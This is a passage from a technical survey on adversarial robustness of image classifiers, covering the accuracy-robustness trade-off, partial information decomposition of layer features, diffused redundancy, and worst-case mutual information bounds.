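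*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* suggests that image classifiers contain something similar. A fragile feature that responds to the texture of a dog's nose may be one component of a robust feature for the shape of the whole dog. Many other components might predict "dog" equally well, so two networks could learn different fragile parts of the same robust pattern. The dog example is hypothetical, but it shows why we can't tell whether a layer is fragile from a list of its fragile units.

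### Rotating the layer

Whether single units are robust also depends on which directions count as units. Rotating a layer replaces its units with weighted sums of them, along axes that are still at right angles. Rotation doesn't change lengths, so the layer's largest shift stays the same. If the next layer's weights undo the rotation, the network's outputs also stay the same.

Goh showed that mixing a robust feature with a useless, fragile one can produce a non-robust feature. Suppose a layer holds the two as separate units, $a$ and $b$. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt2$. If $b$ is fragile enough, neither new unit is robust, although adding them together still recovers $a$ up to a constant factor.

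The number of robust neurons in a layer depends on the choice of axes as well as on what the layer computes. One reason to prefer the network's own axes is that the ReLU acts on each unit separately, so rotating its input would change the output. But a linear classifier that reads the layer after the ReLU works equally well with any axes.

Garg and colleagues allow for this freedom in their guarantee for $k$ features taken together on a data set. They bound the distance between the attacked features and some invertible linear transformation of the original ones, with a factor of $\sqrt{k}$ in the bound. An attack may therefore mix the features. A linear classifier fitted to the transformed features could do as well as before, but one with fixed weights might not, because the transformation can depend on the attack.

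### Ten thousand weak features and one strong one

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a data model that shows how stable features can combine into an unstable representation. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature, $x_1$, equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of $d$ weak features is normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, independently of the others given the label.

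Let $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$. The sign of one weak feature is right about 51% of the time. Averaging all of them leaves the mean at $0.03y$ but reduces the standard deviation within each class to $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average is right about 99.9% of the time.

An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.06 can subtract $0.06y$ from every weak feature, which changes their means from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$. The average is then wrong about 99.9% of the time. The same budget can only move $x_1$ from 1 to 0.94, so its sign stays the same.

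| | Largest shift, in standard deviations | Right on clean data | Right under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature | 0.06 | 95% | 95% |
| One weak feature | 0.06 | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| Average of the weak features | 1.9 | 99.87% | 0.13% |

If we measure stability only by how far the attack shifts a feature, all 10,001 features are very stable, and equally so, but their average is not stable. The definition from Ilyas and colleagues does distinguish between individual features, because the attack lowers the strong feature's correlation with the label only from 0.90 to 0.84 but reverses a weak feature's correlation from 0.03 to $-0.03$.

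An $\ell_2$ attacker with a budget of 0.06 can reverse any one weak feature by perturbing only that feature. But the same budget can move the average by only $0.06/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.0006$, and the average is still right 99.8% of the time. Moving the average's mean to zero takes a perturbation of length 3, whereas a perturbation just longer than 1 flips $x_1$. The average is therefore more accurate under attack than the "robust" feature at every $\ell_2$ budget.

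Averaging works so well here because every example contains all the weak signals. When the data instead form several clusters, keeping the features separate can be better. *Feature Averaging* (2024) proves that, for such data, training a two-layer ReLU network on labels for the individual features makes it optimally robust.

A feature can also be fragile because it is small, even if it predicts the label well. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) uses synthetic data in which robust features have high amplitude, while non-robust features have low amplitude but are more numerous. The weak features of Tsipras and colleagues instead have ordinary amplitude and a low correlation with the label. Both kinds fail under attack because the shift is larger than the signal.

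### The trade-off between accuracy and robustness

No cleverer way of combining the features can escape the problem in this data model. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier's clean error is at most $e$, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,e$$

against an $\ell_\infty$ attacker with a budget of at least $2\eta$. For $p=0.95$ the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy, the limit on robust accuracy is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only $x_1$ reaches it.

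The proof depends on the examples where $x_1$ and the weak features disagree. In clean data, they point to different labels in about 5% of examples, and the weak features are nearly always right. The attack makes the weak features look as they would for the other class, so they disagree with $x_1$ in about 95% of examples, and $x_1$ is right in nearly all of these. Nothing in the input distinguishes a natural disagreement from one the attacker created. If a classifier follows $x_1$ in 20% of disagreements, it loses 20% of 5%, or one percentage point, of clean accuracy, and its accuracy under attack is 20% of 95%, or 19%.

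Ordinary training favors clean accuracy over robust accuracy, which is the wrong trade-off when an attack is expected. For slightly stronger weak features ($\eta$ of at least 0.04), Tsipras and colleagues prove that a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, reaches over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. With adversarial training, it gives the weak features zero weight, and its clean and robust accuracy both equal $p$. The reason can be seen at $\eta = 0.03$, where a weight of $w$ on a weak feature adds $0.03w$ to the average score for the correct label but allows the attacker to subtract $0.06w$.

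Real networks show a similar pattern. Tsipras and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with several $\ell_\infty$ perturbation budgets and tested each one against attacks within its training budget. A network with standard training had 92.2% accuracy on unperturbed images.

| Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% |
| 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% |

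At $8/255$, mixing clean images into the training batches raised clean accuracy to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy to 37.6%. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found that the more accurate ones were generally less robust.

Images may not resemble the data model. The model has the trade-off built in, since no classifier can be both very accurate and robust on these data, even with unlimited examples. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge this assumption. They answer the objection that people seem to be both accurate and robust by noting that people score below machines on some benchmarks, possibly because the machines use brittle features that people ignore.

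*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) offers a different explanation for a loss of accuracy. In its data, many large, robust features together determine the label exactly through some rule, so a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. One tiny feature also matches the label exactly. For any size of data set, there are rules for which it is easy to learn an accurate classifier, by using the tiny feature, but impossible to learn one that is also robust. The loss of accuracy here comes from a lack of data, not from a conflict between accuracy and robustness.

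At least part of the measured drop in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was avoidable. At $8/255$, the most robust model in Bunzel's comparison beats the adversarially trained network in the table on both measures, and it even beats the ordinary network on clean accuracy. The data model explains how a trade-off can arise, but results from any one generation of networks are weak evidence of how much of it is unavoidable.

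### What a downstream classifier gains

If a layer's representation is stable, a classifier built on it can have guaranteed robustness, provided the classifier's output doesn't change too quickly. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in its input. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that if the sign of a score decides between two classes and the score is at least $s$ away from zero, no adversarial example is closer than $s/L$. With more classes, the safe $\ell_2$ distance is the gap between the top two class scores divided by $\sqrt2 L$, according to *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024).

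Bounds on single units also give a guarantee, but a looser one. If unit $i$ can move by at most $s_i$ and the score is $\sum_i v_i z_i$, the score can move by at most $\sum_i |v_i| s_i$. For 100 units that can each move by 0.5, with weights of 0.1, this bound is 5. It is exact if the rows of $W$ are identical. If they are orthogonal, the score can move by only 0.5, so the bound is ten times too large. To certify a score of 1 this way, we would have to reduce every unit's maximum movement from 0.5 to below 0.1, even though the orthogonal layer was already safe.

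If several features each stay positively correlated with the label under attack, their sum with positive weights does too, because the worst case for a sum is never worse than the sum of the separate worst cases. Subtracting one such feature from another can produce a feature that is not robust. Let $f_1 = y + u$ and $f_2 = 0.9y + u$, where $u$ is shared noise with a standard deviation of 1, and suppose an attacker can shift each feature independently by 0.1. Alone, $f_1$ is right 84% of the time, or 82% under attack, and $f_2$ is almost as good. Ordinary training would favour the difference $f_1 - f_2 = 0.1y$, because it contains no noise and is always right on clean data. But the attacker can turn it into $-0.1y$, which makes every prediction wrong.

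Robust features therefore don't guarantee a robust classifier, and Garg and colleagues don't claim a general theorem that they do. They say only that one can hope for a robust model if the classifier on top is "reasonably Lipschitz". This condition discourages the use of small differences like the 0.1 here, because turning them into a confident score takes large weights.

One theorem covers an artificial data set of two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space, with radii 1 and $R>1$. Two random points on a sphere of radius $r$ are almost always about $r\sqrt2$ apart. If we connect all pairs of points up to a distance slightly greater than $\sqrt2$, the points on the inner sphere form one connected group and those on the outer sphere stay isolated. Perturbations of up to $(R-1)/8$ don't change this. The resulting features send nearly all of the inner sphere to one point and nearly all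 of the outer sphere to another, so almost any classifier trained on them is nearly perfect, even under attack. The theorem works because the features already separate the two spheres, so the classifier doesn't need to combine them in a way that could lose robustness.

On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Garg and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 20 features of this type. It beat a small adversarially trained network at large perturbations. However, they tested it with adversarial images made for that network, because attacking their own features directly took too much computation, and they acknowledge that stronger attacks might work better.

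The choice of classifier also matters in practice. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) tested several classifiers on the same fixed representation. Those that assign an input to the class of the nearest stored prototype were more robust to moderate and large attacks than linear ones. A training penalty on the Lipschitz constant helped the linear classifiers only on MNIST. Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020) prove in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* that no classifier can make up for a representation that loses too much information under attack.

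Selecting features individually can still be a good strategy against an $\ell_\infty$ attacker. When Tsipras and colleagues trained an ordinary linear classifier to tell fives from sevens using only the pixels most correlated with the label, it was more robust than an adversarially trained one. In their data model, the same selection keeps only $x_1$ and reduces clean accuracy from 99.9% to 95%, a loss that any real robustness requires there. Against an $\ell_2$ attacker with a budget of 0.06, this loss would bring no benefit, because the selection would discard 10,000 individually fragile features whose average is still right 99.8% of the time.

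## How mutual information divides among features

A layer's stability and the information it carries about the label both depend on how its features combine. For a layer with features $Z=(Z_1,\dots,Z_n)$ and a label $Y$, the mutual information $I(Z;Y)$ can be smaller or larger than the sum $\sum_i I(Z_i;Y)$ over individual features.

Two small cases show both possibilities. In each, the label is a fair bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability.

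- **Copies.** Both features equal the label. Each carries 1 bit, so the sum is 2 bits, but the pair carries only 1.
- **Exclusive-or.** The features are independent fair bits, and the label is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. (This is the earlier example of a label that is the product of two features, with 0 and 1 as the values.) Each feature carries 0 bits, but the pair carries 1.

### The chain rule

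Suppose we learn the features one at a time. Our uncertainty about the label starts at $H(Y)$, falls to $H(Y|Z_1)$, then to $H(Y|Z_1,Z_2)$, and ends at $H(Y|Z)$. The total drop is the sum of the separate drops:

$$H(Y)-H(Y|Z) = \big[H(Y)-H(Y|Z_1)\big] + \big[H(Y|Z_1)-H(Y|Z_1,Z_2)\big] + \dots$$

The left side is $I(Z;Y)$. Each bracket is a conditional mutual information, the amount that one feature adds for somebody who already knows the earlier ones. This gives the chain rule:

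$$I(Z;Y) = \sum_{i=1}^n I(Z_i;Y\,|\,Z_1,\dots,Z_{i-1}).$$

The terms in the chain rule are never negative, and their total is the same in any order, but each feature's share depends on its place in the order. If two features are both copies of a one-bit label, the first gets the whole bit and the second gets nothing, whereas the second gets the whole bit if the features are independent fair bits and the label is their exclusive-or.

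Most features fall between these extremes. For example, two features might each identify a panda or a gibbon correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. The first carries 0.28 bits, as calculated earlier. The two agree on 68% of pictures, and when they agree they are right 94% of the time, which leaves 0.32 bits of uncertainty. When they disagree, 1 bit remains. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.54 bits, so the pair carries 0.46 bits and the second feature adds only 0.18.

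A unit's share of the mutual information is the information it provides alone if it is counted first, and the information the layer would lose without it if it is counted last. A unit with a copy elsewhere in the layer may therefore have a large share when counted first and none when counted last.

### Total correlation

The gap between the whole and the sum of the parts has an exact formula. Mutual information is symmetric, so we can also write $I(Z;Y)=H(Z)-H(Z|Y)$. The total correlation of the features is

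$$TC(Z)=\sum_i H(Z_i)-H(Z).$$

It is zero when the features are independent and grows as they become more dependent. The conditional version, $TC(Z|Y)=\sum_i H(Z_i|Y)-H(Z|Y)$, measures the dependence that remains among inputs with the same label. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$TC(Z)-TC(Z|Y) = \sum_i\big[H(Z_i)-H(Z_i|Y)\big]-\big[H(Z)-H(Z|Y)\big] = \sum_i I(Z_i;Y)-I(Z;Y),$$

and rearranging gives

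$$I(Z;Y)=\sum_i I(Z_i;Y)-TC(Z)+TC(Z|Y).$$

For the copies, each feature has an entropy of 1 bit and so does the pair, so $TC(Z)=1+1-1=1$. The label determines both features, so $TC(Z|Y)=0$. For exclusive-or, the features are independent, so $TC(Z)=0$. But once we know the label, either feature determines the other, so $TC(Z|Y)=1+1-1=1$.

| Case, in bits | Sum of single features | $TC(Z)$ | $TC(Z\mid Y)$ | $I(Z;Y)$ |
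|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two 80% features | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.46 |

Dependence within a class can therefore be useful. In the earlier example, taking the difference between two robust features cancelled their noise because they shared it. All the quantities in the formula describe clean data, and an attack can change every one of them.

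### Averaging over orders

One way to remove the dependence on order is to average over all orders. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, gives each player the average amount they add to a shared payoff when players join in a random order. For features, each share is the feature's average chain-rule term over all $n!$ orders. The shares are never negative and add up to $I(Z;Y)$.

The average gives half a bit to each copy and half a bit to each exclusive-or feature, even though removing one copy loses no information and removing one exclusive-or feature loses all of it. The average therefore doesn't show whether features duplicate each other or are informative only together.

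In a third case, $Z_1$ is a random bit, $Z_2$ is the exclusive-or of that bit and the label, and $Z_3$ is the label itself. We can recover the label from $Z_3$ alone or from $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ together. Of the six orders of adding the features, $Z_3$ supplies the whole bit of information about the label in four, and $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ supply it in one each. The Shapley shares of $Z_1$, $Z_2$ and $Z_3$ are therefore $1/6$, $1/6$ and $2/3$.

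*A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* (Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) discusses a different average, which Reing and colleagues proposed in 2021. It groups the gains by position instead of by feature, giving the average gain from the first feature added, the second and so on. This distinguishes copies (1 bit, then 0) from exclusive-or (0 bits, then 1). In the three-feature case it gives $1/3$, $2/3$ and 0, so most of the information appears to require two features, although $Z_3$ alone has all of it.

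### Unique, redundant and synergistic parts

Partial information decomposition sorts the information by kind. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, divide what two features carry into information that only $Z_1$ has ($U_1$), information that only $Z_2$ has ($U_2$), redundant information that either one provides ($R$) and synergistic information that only the combination provides ($S$). These parts have to satisfy

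$$\begin{aligned} I(Z_1;Y)&=U_1+R,\\ I(Z_2;Y)&=U_2+R,\\ I(Z_1,Z_2;Y)&=U_1+U_2+R+S. \end{aligned}$$

The three equations have four unknowns. Subtracting the first two from the third leaves $S-R$, so ordinary mutual information determines the difference between synergy and redundancy but not the value of either one. The total correlation formula has the same limitation.

Williams and Beer supply the missing equation with a definition of redundancy. For each value of the label, they calculate how much each feature reduces the surprise of that value, on average, and take the smaller of the two numbers. They then average over the label's values:

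$$R=\sum_y p(y)\,\min_i I(Y{=}y;Z_i).$$

One of their examples can be restated with animals. Cats, dogs and horses are equally common, one unit is active only for dogs, and another only for horses. Each unit carries 0.92 bits about which animal is present, and the pair carries all 1.58. The redundancy is 0.58 bits, because either unit at least narrows three animals down to two. Each unit also carries $1/3$ bit of unique information, since only the first can confirm a dog and only the second a horse. The last $1/3$ bit is synergistic, because it takes both units to recognise a cat. The total correlation formula gives only redundancy minus synergy, which is 0.25 bits. In another of their examples, half a bit of redundancy cancels half a bit of synergy, so the information in the single features adds up to the right total by coincidence.

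With more features, the parts can be redundancies between synergies. In the three-feature case above, the method assigns the whole bit to a single part, the information available either from $Z_3$ or from $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ jointly. The number of parts grows very fast. Ehrlich and colleagues give 7,579 parts for five features, with only 31 mutual informations to constrain them, and over 7.8 million for six. *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* (2018) points out that the structure of the decomposition doesn't determine the sizes of the parts, so those depend on how we measure redundancy.

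### The dispute over redundancy

Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 proposed approaches and find no consensus on which is best. Much of the dispute concerns one example, in which two features are independent fair bits and the label is the pair of them, so it has four equally likely values.

| Measure of redundancy | Redundant | Unique to each | Synergistic |
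|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Beer | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Any measure that gives independent features no redundancy here | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |

Harder and colleagues objected in 2013 that the first row can't be right, because the features have nothing in common. Both features provide the same amount of information, but the Williams and Beer measure doesn't account for whether it is the same information.

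The other side renames the four label values A, B, C and D, which shouldn't change anything. Suppose the true value is A, where both bits are 0. The first feature rules out C and D, and the second rules out B and D. Both rule out D, so on this view they share some information. I find neither argument decisive because they use different meanings of "the same information".

*Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that no measure can give independent features zero redundancy in this example and also keep every part nonnegative once there are three features. The proof adds a third feature, the exclusive-or of the first two, and makes the label the list of all three. The label still has only 2 bits of entropy. Any two features are independent, so by assumption they have no redundancy. But any two also determine the third, so each feature's 1 bit is also available from the other two jointly.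 This gives three separate parts of 1 bit each. They add up to 3 bits, but the total is only 2, so some other part must be negative.

Liardi and colleagues describe three ways to avoid the problem. Some measures accept negative parts and interpret them as misinformation. Others keep every part non-negative and accept redundancy between independent features. A third option is to let the parts depend on the names of the label's values. No measure satisfies more than 16 of the 20 properties they compare, and the one that satisfies 16 works only for two features. The dispute continues, and *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (2026) cites three papers from 2025 and 2026 alone on inconsistencies or impossibilities.

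According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), researchers commonly set the redundancy equal to the smaller of $I(Z_1;Y)$ and $I(Z_2;Y)$. This is easy to compute, but the weaker feature then never has any unique information. For the two 80% features, it gives 0.28 bits of redundancy and 0.18 bits of synergy, although their errors are independent. A claim that a layer is highly redundant therefore means little unless the measure is stated.

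### Decomposing a trained layer

Ehrlich and colleagues applied the method to whole layers of small image classifiers. In any network with continuous activations, almost every input produces its own distinct pattern, so a layer formally carries the full entropy of the label, however badly that information is arranged. To avoid this problem, they restricted each unit to four or eight possible values during both training and analysis.

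They then asked how many units somebody must observe together, on average, to obtain a piece of information about the label. If part $\alpha$ has size $\Pi_\alpha$ and requires at least $m_\alpha$ units, the representational complexity is

$$C=\frac{1}{I(Z;Y)}\sum_\alpha \Pi_\alpha\, m_\alpha.$$

A value of 1 means that single units provide everything, and a value of $n$ means that nothing is available without all $n$ units.

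A network trained on handwritten digits had three successive layers of five units, the largest size for which the full calculation was practical, and reached 95.1% test accuracy. Complexity fell during training and was lower in later layers. In a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, with 68.9% test accuracy, complexity stayed level or rose slightly at first, then fell close to 1. In these networks, training seems to move information about the label into single units.

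These numbers depend on how redundancy is measured, which is disputed. For example, a label with four values can be written in binary across two units. Under the Williams and Beer measure, half of the information is then synergistic and $C=1.5$. Under a measure that gives independent features no redundancy, $C=1$. Ehrlich and colleagues used a third measure, which gives $C=1.67$ for 16 values written across four units. The downward trend may well hold under other measures, but values of $C$ from different measures aren't comparable.

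Late in training, complexity was also consistently higher on test images than on training images. The gap was especially wide when the network had to memorise random labels. It may be connected to overfitting, but Ehrlich and colleagues don't draw a firm conclusion.

Larger layers still cannot be analysed in full. Analysing five randomly chosen units can underestimate complexity by missing synergies that involve more units, or overestimate it by treating information as synergistic when an unselected unit contains all of it. Merging units into groups of $d$ is safer, because the true complexity then lies between the measured value and $d$ times that value. For a layer of 500 units in five groups, however, $d$ is 100, so the bounds differ by a factor of 100 and are almost uninformative.

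### Neurons with their own information goals

The decomposition can also serve as a training goal. *A General Framework for Interpretable Neural Learning* (Makkeh, Graetz and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS* in 2025) introduces "infomorphic" networks, in which each neuron adjusts its own weights to maximise a local goal. Each neuron has two groups of inputs, one with the data and one with context, such as the label or the other neurons' outputs. The decomposition applies to the neuron's output, with the two groups of inputs in place of the features. The goal is a weighted sum of the two unique parts, the redundancy, the synergy and the remaining randomness in the output.

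The choice of weights determines what the neuron learns. To classify handwritten digits, Makkeh and colleagues gave each of ten neurons the image as data and one entry of the label as context. They set the weight on redundancy to 1, so each neuron learned to output the information the image and label share. Weights of 0.1 on the unique and synergistic parts kept neurons from settling on a constant output. Test accuracy averaged 89.7%, against 91.9% for logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. Without the label input at test time, the neurons compute the same kind of function as logistic regression, so they couldn't be expected to beat it.

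A second experiment used unique information to make neurons learn different features. Each of eight neurons maximised the information it carried about the image that the other seven did not. Eight horizontal bars each appeared in an image with probability one half, for a total of 8 bits. Almost all the neurons learned different bars, and the layer's total information approached 8 bits. The occasional failures occurred when two neurons learned the same bar, which left both with high redundancy and little unique information.

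In a memory task, 100 neurons stored 35 patterns when they maximised the redundancy between an outside pattern and the rest of the network's activity. A classical Hopfield network, a standard model of associative memory, stored 14. *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks* (2025) develops this use of redundancy. *What should a neuron aim for?* (2024) extends the classification work but leaves deeper networks to future work.

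These experiments make it plausible that giving each neuron its own goal can produce useful layers. But the experiments use very small networks, and the goals don't involve perturbed inputs, so a neuron could meet its goal with a fragile feature.

### Random subsets of a layer

A cruder test for large networks is to discard most of a layer and see how well the rest works. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023), Nanda, Speicher and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet, kept a random subset of units from the second-to-last layer, and trained a linear classifier on that subset for a new task. With 20% of the 2,048 units in a ResNet-50, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was within 5% of the full layer's accuracy.

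The table shows the share of units that could be discarded at random while keeping 90% of the full layer's accuracy. Flowers and Pets are photo datasets with 102 and 37 classes, respectively.

| Network | Units | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |
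| ViT S-16 | 384 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 80% |

The choice of units made little difference, so the redundancy is spread through the layer. The task mattered more, perhaps because tasks with about 100 classes need more information.

A wide layer of informative units is almost bound to be redundant. The CIFAR-10 label has only 3.32 bits of entropy, so if each of 2,048 units carried 0.1 bits about it, the single-feature terms would add up to 205 bits, and $TC(Z)$ would have to exceed $TC(Z|Y)$ by more than 201. The experiments fit this explanation. When Nanda and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with only eight units in this layer, it needed over 90% of them to come close to its full accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, and a penalty on correlated units made almost no difference to the redundancy.

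Units can be redundant in this way without being copies of each other. If 100 units are each right 80% of the time with independent errors, a majority vote of any 21 of them is right 99.9% of the time. This matters for robustness because, as in the linear layers earlier, units with new directions can make a layer harder to attack, whereas copies can't. The accuracy of random subsets doesn't show whether a layer contains copies or units with new directions.

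A few classes account for a disproportionate share of the lost accuracy, so a subset of features can nearly match the full layer's average accuracy and still fail on some of those classes.

Adversarially trained networks had more diffused redundancy than ordinary ones. In a ResNet-50 trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3, a random 10% of the units scored above 0.9 for similarity to the full layer, on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary ResNet-50 needed a larger share of its units to reach that score. Adversarial training may cause more units to carry the same robust signals. But Nanda and colleagues measured similarity and accuracy on clean images, and a subset that preserves clean accuracy could still lose much more accuracy under attack than the full layer does.

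## How much information survives the worst perturbation

Mutual information measured on clean data can overstate how useful a layer is when someone attacks the input. Worst-case information, the least mutual information that a feature or a layer retains over all allowed perturbations, is a better measure then. But this measure only makes sense if the information is finite, and in a neural network it usually isn't.

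### Why information needs noise

Suppose a feature's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If we round them to one binary digit, the feature carries 1 bit about the input. If we keep ten digits, it carries 10 bits, and the number of bits grows without limit as we keep more digits. A deterministic layer with continuous outputs therefore typically carries infinite information about its input. *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability* (Terzi, Achille and colleagues, 2021) points this out for invertible layers, whose exact output determines the input.

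Information about the label stays finite, but exact outputs identify almost every input, and therefore its label. Ehrlich and colleagues avoided this problem by restricting each unit to a few values. With exact outputs, the label usually remains identifiable after an attack, even if the network misclassifies every image, so this measure usually shows no loss of information.

To get a meaningful number, we have to round the outputs or add noise to them. If a feature follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ and we add bell-curve noise with standard deviation $\tau$, it carries

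$$\tfrac12\log_2\!\big(1+\sigma^2/\tau^2\big)$$

bits about its noiseless value. For $\sigma=1$, this is 3.3 bits with noise of 0.1 and 6.6 bits with noise of 0.01. The noise should be in proportion to each unit's own spread, because a fixed amount would bring back the scale problem.

### Representation vulnerability

Zhu and colleagues define worst-case information in terms of the input $X$, not the label. An attacker moves every input by at most $\epsilon$, which turns $X$ into $X'$. The representation vulnerability of $g$ is the largest fall in information that such a move can cause:

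$$RV_\epsilon(g) = \sup_{X'}\big[I(X;g(X)) - I(X';g(X'))\big].$$

The possible distributions of $X'$ form an $\infty$-Wasserstein ball. The vulnerability can't be negative, because the attacker can leave the inputs unchanged. Subtracting it from the clean information gives the worst-case information. The definition works with any norm and doesn't require labels, and rescaling a unit doesn't change its vulnerability.

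Zhu and colleagues first study a representation that outputs a single bit, which avoids the problem of infinite information. Suppose the label is $\pm1$ with equal probability, and a weighted sum of the inputs follows a bell curve around the label with a standard deviation of 1. The representation is the sign of this sum, and the attacker can shift the sum by up to 1.

On clean data, the sign is positive half the time, so it carries 1 bit about the input. It matches the label 84% of the time. The attacker destroys the most information about the input by pushing every sum upwards. The sign is then positive 74% of the time and carries 0.83 bits, so the vulnerability is 0.17 bits. To cause errors, the attacker instead pushes each sum against its label, which lowers accuracy to 50%.

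For data of this kind, the vulnerability limits how far accuracy can fall, and vice versa. Let $G$ be the gap between clean and robust accuracy for the best classifier that uses the bit, and let $H_2(q)$ be the entropy of a variable that takes one of its two values with probability $q$. Then

$$1-H_2\big(\tfrac12-\tfrac{G}{2}\big)\;\le\; RV_\epsilon(g)\;\le\; 1-H_2\big(\tfrac12-G\big).$$

In the example, $G$ is 0.34 and the two limits are 0.09 and 0.37 bits. (The paper prints the limits in the opposite order, which can't be right, since the first would then exceed the second.)

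### A lower limit on robust error

The main theorem covers any representation and any number of equally common classes. Whatever classifier $h$ somebody builds on $g$, its error rate under attack is at least

$$1-\frac{\min_{X'} I(X';g(X'))+\log 2}{\log(\text{number of classes})}.$$

The proof uses Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates a classifier's error rate to the information its guess carries about the label. Suppose a classifier is wrong with probability $e$. Somebody who knows its guess needs at most 1 more bit to learn whether the guess is right. If it is wrong, they need at most $\log_2 k$ further bits to learn the label, where $k$ is the number of classes. On average, the remaining uncertainty is therefore at most $1+e\log_2 k$ bits. The label started with $\log_2 k$ bits of uncertainty, so the guess must carry at least $\log_2 k-1-e\log_2 k$ bits about it. The classifier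 computes its guess from $g(X')$, so the guess can't carry more information about the label than $g(X')$ has about $X'$. Rearranging gives the theorem.

If 1.5 bits survive and there are ten classes, the error rate is at least $1-(1.5+1)/3.32$, or about 25%. This bound is slightly loose because the proof allows a full bit for learning whether a guess is right, which often takes less, and counts ten possible labels after a wrong guess, when only nine remain. Using the exact values gives a tighter bound.

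| Surviving information, ten classes | Minimum error, Zhu and colleagues | Minimum error, exact amounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 70% | 90% |
| 1 bit | 40% | 42% |
| 1.5 bits | 25% | 30% |
| 2 bits | 10% | 19% |
| 3 bits | 0 | 3% |

With only two classes, the theorem as stated is useless because the one-bit $\log 2$ term equals the label's entire entropy, so the lower bound on the error is never above zero.

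High worst-case information is necessary for a robust classifier but not sufficient, mainly because the information may be unrelated to the label. In the one-bit example, the sign carries 1 bit about the input, and at least 0.83 bits survive any attack. The sign also carries 0.37 bits about the label on clean data, but an attacker can remove all of them. A layer that recorded only the background of each photograph could retain hundreds of bits under attack and still not help distinguish pandas from gibbons.

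Even if all the information about the label survives, a classifier may fail to use it. Suppose a feature equals the label, $+1$ or $-1$, and an attacker can shift it by up to 0.9. The attacked values for the two labels never overlap, so the full bit survives, and a classifier with a threshold at 0 is always right. A classifier with a threshold at 0.5 also makes no errors on clean data, but an attack can make it wrong on every positive example.

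### Estimates from trained networks

To estimate these quantities for images, Zhu and colleagues train a second network, $T$, to score pairs that consist of an image and a layer's outputs. They adjust $T$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real pairs}}[T]-\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched pairs}}\big[e^{T}\big],$$

which rewards high scores for outputs that belong to the image and low scores for outputs that belong to another one. For any $T$, this expression is at most the true mutual information. To estimate the worst case, they alternate between two steps: PGD perturbs the images to lower the expression, and $T$ adapts to raise it again.

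The result can be too low if the scoring network is limited, or too high if the attack misses the worst perturbation, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true worst case.

They applied this method to the final class scores of several CIFAR-10 networks, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $8/255$. Networks whose scores were less vulnerable also had a smaller gap between clean and robust accuracy. In ordinary networks, the estimated worst-case information and the robust accuracy were both close to zero, while the theorem's upper bound on robust accuracy was about 30%. Adversarially trained networks reached a robust accuracy of about 50%, with an upper bound of about 75%. The highest estimate was 1.08 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits) for a DenseNet-121, which limits its robust accuracy to 77.0%.

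These limits are uncertain because some of the information estimates are probably too low. For ordinary networks, the estimated information on clean images was at most 1.25 nats. With a perturbation budget of zero, the same theorem would then limit clean accuracy to 84%, but even the small ordinary network that Zhu and colleagues trained for comparison reached 86.3%. The true limits for the adversarially trained networks may therefore be higher than 77%. The estimates are more useful for comparing networks than for setting limits on accuracy.

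Zhu and colleagues also measured single units, treating each of the 128 units in the second convolutional layer of a small network as a separate feature of a 10-by-10-pixel patch. They averaged the results over two adversarially trained networks and two ordinary ones. Under attack, units in the adversarially trained networks lost visibly less information. The losses in this early layer weren't large enough to rule out a robust classifier. The difference between the two kinds of network was clearer in higher layers, and they suggest that vulnerable units there could limit the robustness of the whole network.

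### Training a layer to keep its information

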